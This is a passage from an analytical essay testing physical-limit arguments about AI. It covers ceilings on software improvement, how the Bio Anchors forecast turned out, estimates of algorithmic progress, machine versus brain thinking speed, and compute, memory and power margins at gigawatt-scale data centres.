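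A critic asked Davidson why "fundamental improvements" to the brain's learning algorithm would improve efficiency 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million times, when known physical limits such as Landauer's barely constrain the figure. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements beyond the brain's efficiency and asked them to guess the gains. He called this part of the estimate "especially ungrounded" and agreed to add further warnings to the paper, but still thought the ranges were somewhat informative. He pointed out that ten orders of magnitude is more than the total efficiency gain in many fields of technology, so progress might well stop before then. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will achieve larger gains, but it is weak evidence of where the limit lies.

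Forethought acknowledges much of this. It calls the estimate a rough research note, sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and expects that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any limit. It also thinks the true limit for software could be higher than 12 orders of magnitude.

One argument about software is deductive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* observes that fixed hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, so it can hold at most 2^n programs. At least one of them must be as good as any other, so software can't keep improving forever on the same hardware. The argument is sound whether the ceiling is two orders of magnitude above present systems or two hundred, so it doesn't establish how much improvement remains.

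The paper argues that the ceiling is high because humans were the first species able to do science, and so are unlikely to be the best possible at it, and because human abilities vary widely. These are good reasons to expect some room above the human level, but they don't favour 12 orders of magnitude over 6 or 20.

### Biological Anchors

Nobody can yet check Forethought's estimate, but six years of data now exist for an older forecast of the same type. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report known as Bio Anchors, which forecast when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

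Her model compares the number of FLOP it would take to train transformative AI using the methods of 2020 with the effective compute available, which grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches that number.

Cotra did not know the requirement, so she used six guesses based on biology, called anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three anchors assume a neural network that computes about as fast as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it. They differ in how long the network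 must act, from seconds to years, before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all were too low.

Physics plays a small part in these estimates. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* uses energy to set an upper bound on the computation evolution could have involved. The bound is 2 × 10^40 FLOP when calculated from calories and 6 × 10^40 FLOP when calculated from the energy brains consume, both a little below Cotra's figure of 10^41. An upper bound based on Landauer's limit is four to six orders of magnitude looser, because animals compute far less efficiently than the limit allows.

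Analogy plays a larger part in Cotra's estimate. She took her figure for the brain from Carlsmith's work, but she also had to judge how much less efficient a human-designed system would be. She settled on about two and a half orders of magnitude, give or take one. According to David Schneider-Joseph, commenting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), she drew on comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys and between solar panels and leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. He objects that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. The comparison with kidneys is a poor analogy by Bartha's test, because nothing that makes a dialysis machine inefficient would make a learning algorithm inefficient.

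### How the forecast turned out

Cotra's Bio Anchors report put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander considers that date no longer plausible. He reports that Cotra predicted the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices quite well. But effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold.

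Small differences in an annual rate matter a great deal over long distances. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, crossing it takes

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years,

and at 10.7-fold a year it takes about 12. The first rate leads to 2042 and the second to 2032, with the same anchors and the same physics.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition programs until each matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.68 a year. Cotra suspected that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than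 they would on transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to around three years.

If she had kept the study's own figure, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. Replacing that figure with a threefold gain each year shortens the time to 13 years, and the faster growth of physical computation accounts for the rest of the difference. Her choice of study therefore distorted the estimate somewhat more than her adjustment did. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings available on it.

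Correcting the rate would not have been enough, because Cotra also assumed that algorithms could improve on their 2020 level by only about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor and the shortest of the neural-network anchors, and three for the genome anchor. At threefold a year, software would have reached the two-order limit in a little over four years and stopped improving by 2025. Forethought's figure, published that year, is 12 orders of magnitude, which is nine or ten higher. The difference comes from two sets of judgements about how much better software could get, not from any discovery in physics.

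Alexander's account of the error also understates the importance of the requirement. He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Davidson that builds on Bio Anchors, and says that the model gives a date of 2030 with updated growth rates. But in Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, the new rates (about 12-fold a year, up from 2.5-fold) move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a new estimate of how capable AI already was. Crox judged that the systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure he found hard to ground in data. That estimate lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, and would have moved the date to 2032 on its own.

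An error in the requirement matters less when growth is fast. Growing by four orders of magnitude takes about seven years at 3.6-fold a year and about four years at 10.7-fold. But fast growth may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computation has been rising fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Three more years at that pace would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. Crox slows the growth of computation in his scenarios for this reason.

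### The critics of Bio Anchors

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. He saw no reason why the computation in a brain, or in the history of animal life, should equal the computation that engineers would need. He also expected someone to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as aeroplanes went from impossible to build in 1900 to something many people could build in 1920. He expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones.

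Alexander answers that no such break had happened by early 2026 and that AI had mostly improved along the measured trends. He accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, though existing methods, rather than a new approach, brought it forward.

Some readers thought reasoning models were the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives them some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. But by one estimate, early reasoning models were equivalent to about a tenfold gain in training efficiency. That is one year's progress at the observed growth rate, far too little to make a forecast across twelve orders of magnitude irrelevant. Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors are harder to answer. Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors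 roughly cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, but he admits that this may have been luck.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained instead that the model's complexity obscured its dependence on one or two numbers. He thought the main one was Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, any computing requirement eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast takes some background conditions for granted, and that Moore's law turned out to matter little. But nostalgebraist had also pointed out that the model's weakest number, its forecast for algorithms, rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

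Alexander's review led to further debate about why that number was wrong. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, in which case she would have offset a better figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because she had used the one suitable study. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

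This can't establish her motives, as the commenter acknowledged, but the exchange does show that reasonable changes to any one of several inputs could have moved the date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had argued earlier that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the most important rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

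### Measuring algorithmic progress

The threefold rate that replaced Cotra's figure is itself uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed for a given performance had fallen by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects this estimate and later ones, whose uncertainty ranges span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of software progress would take 40 years at twofold a year and seven years at fiftyfold.

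The rate depends on what researchers measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Matching a model can be much easier than being the first to reach its level, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% of the computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so a developer with no larger model to copy would not get the same saving.

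Much of the progress may also come from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters label as "algorithmic" any progress that computation does not explain, and that a large part of it comes from better training text. Steven Byrnes works through a case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a program called nanochat matched it for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that the saving breaks down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the program to the machine, and 8 from better data. If the guess is roughly right, better learning algorithms account for less than a third of the saving, measured in orders of magnitude.

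#### Gains that grow with scale

The most direct experiments are those of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period and compared how much computation each version needed. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, far short of the estimated 22,000-fold.

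Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 in their data. It reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of training runs in 2023. A better rule for dividing computation between parameters and text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. The Transformer and the division rule, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of that total.

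This makes the rate of progress depend on the point of comparison. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs. Their algorithms would appear to improve every year compared with LSTMs, because larger runs bring out more of the Transformer's advantage, but would not improve at all compared with the Transformer of 2018. Gundlach and colleagues calculate both rates for a recent type of Transformer and get 63% a year and zero.

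| What researchers compared | Annual gain | Time to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.68-fold | 53 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023, in Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 25 years |
| The cheapest way to match existing models, 2023–2025, in MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 years |
| Recent Transformers against LSTMs, in Gundlach and colleagues | 1.63-fold | 57 years |
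| Recent Transformers against earlier Transformers, in Gundlach and colleagues | None | Never |

A serious weakness of the experiments is that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them at large scale as they have Transformers. The results also stop in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI's essay notes that capabilities improved over the following years even when training computation grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

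If gains from software depend on scale, Forethought's terms are not independent. Its separate figure for software, 12 orders of magnitude, describes what AI systems could achieve by rewriting programs while the stock of chips stays fixed. But much of the past progress that makes such a figure look attainable may have required larger training runs, which could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. Larger scale could also increase the gains from software, since some innovation that looks useless on today's machines might be enormously useful on machines a million times larger.

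## From signal delay to speed of thought

Estimates of how much computation a task takes do not show how quickly a machine could do it. Transistors switch far more often than neurons fire, and signals cross a computer far faster than they cross a brain. Several writers conclude from these differences that machines could think thousands or millions of times faster than people.

### Where the multipliers come from

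In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a more detailed passage from his 2014 book of the same name. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system under the same limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

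These ratios compare components. When Bostrom describes whole minds, he picks a speed as an illustration. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagines an emulation, a computer model of a whole brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

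Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do derive a multiplier for the speed of thought, the factor of 10,000 mentioned earlier. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide a billion transistor switchings a second by 100 neuron spikes a second, then divide the result by 1,000, allowing 1,000 switchings for each spike.

### The number of steps in sequence

The time a task takes is the number of steps that must happen one after another, n, multiplied by the time each step takes, t. A machine is therefore faster than a brain by a factor of

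(n_brain × t_brain) / (n_machine × t_machine).

Engineers and biologists can measure t, the time per step. The two values of n, the number of sequential steps that a machine and a brain each need, are requirement premises, and the speed of a transistor or an axon does not determine either of them. Bostrom's factor of ten million applies to the speed of thought only if a machine needs as many clock cycles in sequence as a brain needs spikes.

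Firing rates are also a poor measure of how fast the brain carries out successive steps. According to AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, an average neuron fires only about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Using that average instead of the peak would make the computer's apparent speed advantage at least a hundred times larger. But a signal can pass quickly along a chain of neurons that each fire only once a second. A more useful figure is Bostrom's upper limit of roughly a hundred sequential operations for anything the brain does in under a second.

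Yudkowsky and Soares provide the missing premise with their figure of 1,000 transistor operations per spike. The figure counts only operations in sequence, so a million transistors that switch at the same moment add one step. Critics who object that reproducing a spike takes far more operations, perhaps billions, misread the argument.

The figure is still a judgement. It covers the signal a spike carries and leaves out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus on how many transistors that decision takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switchings in sequence. Their argument, that biological computation tends to happen in parallel, is reasonable. But if the true number were a million, the machine would be only ten times faster than a person, and at ten million it would be no faster.

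Their calculation also omits the time that signals take to travel between chips. A brain that takes 100 steps a second has ten milliseconds for each, so a machine 10,000 times faster has one microsecond. At Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, that machine would need 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 2,200 B200 chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) reports that even a fast network takes about a microsecond to send one message between machines. In any step that depended on a distant chip, the message alone would take up all the available time. A machine a million times faster than a brain would have ten nanoseconds for each step. Light travels three metres in that time, so about 220,000 chips, drawing 220 million watts, would have to fit within three metres of one another. A design that kept most messages local would ease the problem. Better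 chips would too, but the book's claim is about hardware that already exists.

### Steps in a language model

Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that one tick of a chip's clock does not correspond to any useful computation. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but Nvidia's A100 takes around 30 ticks just to read from its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory. Defenders of the speed argument reply that a single spike from a neuron is not a useful piece of thinking either.

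A language model's speed can be measured in a larger unit, the layer-step. The model computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A model with 100 layers that produces 100 tokens a second performs 10,000 layer-steps a second. That is 50 times a neuron's peak rate of 200 firings a second, or 100 times Bostrom's figure for how many operations the brain can perform in sequence in a second.

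Hardware can already do better than these round numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126 layers. In November of that year, the chip company Cerebras reported running it at 969 tokens a second. If each token took a full pass through the model, that is about 122,000 layer-steps a second, or about 610 times a neuron's peak rate. For clusters of ordinary GPUs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow at least nine microseconds for each multiplication of two grids of numbers, including communication. A layer needs at least two of these in sequence, so the cluster can manage at most about 55,000 layer-steps a second. They think engineers might cut the delay tenfold without a new kind of technology, which would raise the rate to about 2,800 times a neuron's peak. Bostrom's ratio for components is still more than 3,000 times higher.

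The speeds that users see depend partly on cost. A commenter in *Don't global clock speeds have to go down* points out that companies get more value from their chips by sharing them among many users, although each user then waits longer. The essay *llms can be faster* rightly warns against judging the possible speed of a human-level AI by a chatbot that produces a few tokens a second, since present speeds do not establish an upper limit.

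A layer-step and a step in the brain may also do very different amounts of work. Falcon-180B, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use as an example, multiplies about 1.2 billion pairs of numbers per token in the main part of each layer. By Carlsmith's figures, between 10^11 and 10^13 signals cross the brain's synapses in ten milliseconds. If each signal is worth one multiplication, the brain does roughly a hundred to ten thousand times as much in a step as the model does. But many of those signals are unrelated to the task at hand, and nobody knows how many layer-steps would replace one brain step.

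It is better to compare how long a machine and a person take to do the same task. Ord reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens to solve a problem from the AIME mathematics contest. At 100 tokens a second, this takes two minutes. Human contestants have three hours for fifteen problems, or twelve minutes each, so the machine is six times faster. If the model has 100 layers, it would take 1.2 million sequential steps, while a person whose brain takes 100 steps a second would take 72,000. The machine performs its steps 100 times faster but needs about 17 times as many. At the speed Cerebras reported, the same 12,000 tokens would take about twelve seconds, making the machine about 58 times faster than the contestant.

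| What is compared | Machine | Brain or person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles and peak firing rate | 2 billion a second | 200 a second | 10 million |
| Speed of signals | 300 million m/s | 120 m/s | 2.5 million |
| Spikes, at 1,000 switchings in sequence for each | 1 million a second | 100 a second | 10,000 |
| Layer-steps of Llama 3.1 405B and peak firing rate | 122,000 a second | 200 a second | 610 |
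| Layer-steps at 100 layers and 100 tokens a second, and peak firing rate | 10,000 a second | 200 a second | 50 |
| Time for one contest problem, at 100 tokens a second | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 |

Only the last row measures how long a piece of thinking takes, and it covers one kind of problem. A model that needed fewer tokens would score better on this measure with the same hardware.

### A limit on training runs

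Signal delay also supports arguments that AI is limited. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the largest training run that developers could finish in three months. Training contains two chains of steps that must happen in order, and adding chips does not shorten either chain. The model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters before it starts the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation passes forward through all the layers and then back through them.

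They assume 100 layers, batches of four million tokens and nine microseconds for each multiplication of grids. The limit then follows in five steps:

1. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so a batch takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches.
3. These batches contain about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
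4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a rule based on Hoffmann's scaling law, the model has about 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
5. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Efficiency falls well before this point. On Nvidia's H100 chips, runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP begin to leave processors idle while they wait for data. That scale was roughly a hundred times that of the largest run when the paper appeared, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach it in about three years if growth continued.

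The limit is proportional to

(b/L × T/t)²,

where b is the batch size, L the number of layers, T the length of the training run and t the delay for each multiplication. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers therefore makes the largest possible run four times as large. Only t has much to do with physics, and light travels 2.7 kilometres in nine microseconds, so most of the delay comes from the design of chips, networks and software.

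The batch size matters because training adjusts a model's parameters in a direction estimated from the batch. A larger batch gives a better estimate, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical size grows as the sixth root of the computation used in training, a rule they derive from a theory of noise in the estimates. For the growth in the number of layers, they rely on the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, because they found little good research on how performance depends on a model's depth and width. They acknowledge that these assumptions are less well justified than they would like.

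The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that batches could grow about as fast as the cube root of computation. Under that rule, the point where efficiency falls rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOP and the absolute limit rises to 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the first figure rather optimistic. A B200 chip would use about 6 × 10^20 joules to perform 3 × 10^33 FLOP, roughly the energy the world uses in a year, so developers would run short of power before data movement stopped them.

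Later studies mostly relate batch size to the number of training tokens. In these terms, the original assumption is an exponent of about 0.33. Schaipp's *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) obtains 0.57 and lists other estimates, including 0.38 from Bergsma and colleagues and 0.69 from DeepSeek. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses 0.47, from Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the results of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula with the new exponents and their other assumptions unchanged.

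| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Largest three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 0.33 | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.38 | 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.47 | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Schaipp | 0.57 | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 0.69 | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

All four new exponents are higher than the baseline, which suggests that the original limit is too low. But the rows are not strictly comparable. Schaipp's exponent describes the batch size that gives the best result for a fixed amount of text, which can differ from the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to about a billion parameters, and the calculation extends their trend to a model about four million times larger.

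*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also questions whether the noise theory behind the baseline applies to language models trained with today's methods. Schaipp notes that Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters, allows larger batches. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless includes the figure of 2 × 10^31 FLOP in an account of hardware limitations, but hardware delay is only part of the calculation, and a better training method could raise the limit by orders of magnitude on the same chips.

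### Tasks paced by the outside world

A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person may still have to wait for other things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster. This would be true if web pages also loaded ten times faster. If a search takes a minute and 20 seconds of that is loading, the faster person needs 24 seconds, which is only 2.5 times faster.

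In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole task speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it spent on thought and half on waiting for experiments. Thinking 10,000 times faster cuts the five years of thought to about four and a half hours, and thinking a million times faster cuts it to under three minutes. Either way, the project still takes about five years. Beyond a modest speed-up, w matters much more than s, and it differs from task to task. A proof in pure mathematics may involve almost no waiting, while faster thinking does not make concrete set sooner. The commenter on clock speeds adds that making a robot's processor a million times faster does not make its arm move a million times faster, and that its cameras still need time to collect enough light for an image.

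Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up is far below the ratios for components because he expects experiments, missing data and human institutions to slow the work down. By the formula, even infinitely fast thought makes the work ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are clinical trials, faster thought alone speeds up development by a factor of less than 1.7. Amodei's estimate therefore also requires AI to reduce the waiting, for example by choosing better experiments or running more of them at once. He argues that AI would increasingly find such ways around the obstacles.

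According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster thought cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold progress back. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important discoveries and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blames the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and use new results. That limit would also delay the spread of discoveries made by a machine.

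Other readers replied that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), described how simple early measurements gave way to experiments on elaborate stacks of materials. Another difficulty is that a list of the most important discoveries in each period may be about the same length however much science people do. The decline therefore does not show how much of their time scientists spend waiting, or how much of that waiting better planning could remove.

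Dettmers reports that research projects that used to take a year now take weeks or days with AI agents. This is closer to a direct measurement and implies a speed-up of ten times or more, but it comes from one researcher's experience in a field where most experiments are computer programs.

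## When the margin is wide enough to absorb the uncertainty

The best defence of arguments from physical limits is that a premise can be very uncertain without affecting the conclusion. For example, a driver has enough fuel for 300 kilometres and thinks the next town is 20 to 80 kilometres away. She knows she can reach it without a better map, but she would need one to know whether she can make the round trip twice, because that could take anything from 80 to 320 kilometres.

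A sensitivity test involves varying each premise of an argument over its credible range and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, nobody can reject the conclusion merely by pointing out that a premise is uncertain.

### One gigawatt

Data centres that can draw a gigawatt (a billion watts) already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle could draw about 1.037 gigawatts in November 2026, not counting cooling. About 80% of the time, these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 1.5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, using up to 1,400 watts. That is just over 10^13 FLOP per joule, so a gigawatt of these chips performs about 10^22 FLOP/s.

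Matching a brain might take anywhere from 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s of computation. The lower figure is the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds the higher one. If one brain-equivalent is the amount needed, the site supplies 10 brain-equivalents if that amount is 10^21 FLOP/s and a billion if it is 10^13. The site therefore supplies at least one brain-equivalent anywhere in the range, but it supplies at least a million only if a brain-equivalent is no more than 10^16 FLOP/s.

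Better chips would raise both ends. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that conventional chips could reach 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 440 times the Blackwell Ultra's rating. They start from Landauer's limit and add one or two orders of magnitude so that transistors switch reliably, which gives between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. They assume that each operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The lower number comes from a multiplier circuit with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, and the higher one allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. They also account for the energy lost in wires and leaking currents, but exclude reversible computing.

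The table applies the same range for the brain to four levels of efficiency.

| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Brain-equivalents on one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, at its rated 4-bit speed | 10^13 | 10 to 1 billion |
| The best conventional chips, in Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10^15 | 4,700 to 470 billion |
| Landauer's limit, at 512 erasures per FLOP | 6 × 10^17 | 600,000 to 6 × 10^13 |
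| Landauer's limit, at 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^7 to 3 × 10^15 |

"At least one brain-equivalent" holds in every row, but "at least a million" holds across the whole range of brain estimates only in the last row. The claim that physics permits a million brain-equivalents on one gigawatt therefore needs a premise about erasures per FLOP, as well as Landauer's limit. A conventional multiplying circuit needs 512 erasures per FLOP, and at that number the claim fails for the highest brain estimate.

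### What the site still needs

FLOP/s are not all that a machine needs, so the sensitivity test has to cover memory and bandwidth too.

A gigawatt site can power at most about 700,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. At 288 gigabytes each, they hold 2 × 10^17 bytes. At one byte per synapse, or 10^14 to 10^15 bytes per brain, that is enough memory for 200 to 2,000 brains. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10^16 bytes to store every connection in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The site could hold about 20 simulations of that size.

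There is therefore enough memory for the "at least one" claim, but not for a billion different minds, however few FLOP/s each needed. A billion copies of one mind might come closer to fitting, since copies can share stored parameters.

The margin for bandwidth is narrower. Epoch AI notes that reading data from memory often limits the speed of AI models more than computation does. Each Blackwell Ultra can read 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, or nearly 6 × 10^18 for the whole site. A program that read 10^15 bytes a hundred times a second would use 10^17 bytes a second, so the site could run more than fifty such programs. If each program had to read all its data every millisecond, the site could run only five. At Izhikevich's 10^16 bytes, it could not run one program that fast. A program that read only the synapses receiving a signal would need much less bandwidth.

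The remaining premise, that suitable software exists and someone can find it, has no numerical range to vary. In a billion seconds, or about 32 years, a brain-equivalent performs between 10^22 and 10^30 FLOP of computation, which covers a brain's lifetime of learning. The site could do the same amount of computation in between one second and three years, but using this as the training time assumes a training method as efficient as the brain's. A method a thousand times less efficient would take between 17 minutes and 3,000 years. The claim that the site could train such a system therefore fails the test, although the claim that it could run one passes.

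### Testing a claim of impossibility

The opposite claim is that no gigawatt site could do what a person does. It passes the test only if every credible value for the smallest sufficient amount of computation is above 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range can't show this, because it contains only estimates of what is enough. Anyone who makes the claim has to rule out every method that needs less computation, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith comments that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

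A better algorithm lowers the amount of computation known to be enough, and a better chip raises the supply, so both strengthen a possibility claim and weaken an impossibility claim. A possibility claim can still fail if its author has underestimated how much computation is enough, for example by leaving out something important that neurons do.

Stiefel and Coggan in effect claim that their argument passes a sensitivity test. They invite readers to put their own values into the equation, and argue that "with any reasonable set of assumptions" a superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more energy than a large industrial nation uses. But between their two results, they change only the number of people the machine has to surpass.

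The table instead varies the computation needed to match one person. It keeps their requirement that the machine be three times as capable and uses chips that perform 10^13 FLOP per joule.

| FLOP/s to match one person | Power to surpass one person | Power to surpass eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 W | 2.4 × 10^10 W, or 2% of US generating capacity |
| 10^15 | 300 W | 2.4 × 10^12 W, or twice US capacity |
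| 10^21 | 3 × 10^8 W, or 0.025% of US capacity | 2.4 × 10^18 W, or 2 million times US capacity |

The claim of impossibility fails across the whole range if the machine has to surpass only one person, but if it has to surpass eight billion, the claim holds at the top of the range and fails at the bottom. In the middle row, the conventional chips that Ho and colleagues think possible would reduce the power from twice US capacity to about 5 billion watts. Stiefel and Coggan avoid these results only through their premise of equal computation, which rules out methods that need less computation.

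An impossibility claim about one method can have an enormous margin. Suppose someone wants to break a code by trying every possible 256-bit key, of which there are about 10^77. If each attempt erases just one bit, Landauer's limit allows a gigawatt site about 3 × 10^29 attempts per second. Running for the age of the universe, it would make about 10^47 attempts and fall short by 30 orders of magnitude. No reasonable change to these figures would make the plan feasible on a machine that erases bits as it works. The code may still be unsafe, though, because a mathematician might find a way to recover the key without trying them all.

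### Electricity and wages

In the dispute over the brain's efficiency, Steven Byrnes relied on a wide margin when he compared a machine's electricity costs with wages.

Byrnes first claimed that a machine using 10,000 times a brain's power would cost less per hour in electricity than the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25. He assumed that a brain uses 12 watts and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which puts the cost at $12 an hour. A reader objected that a brain uses closer to 20 watts, which would raise the cost to $20 and make the claim false. Byrnes then changed the factor to 1,000.

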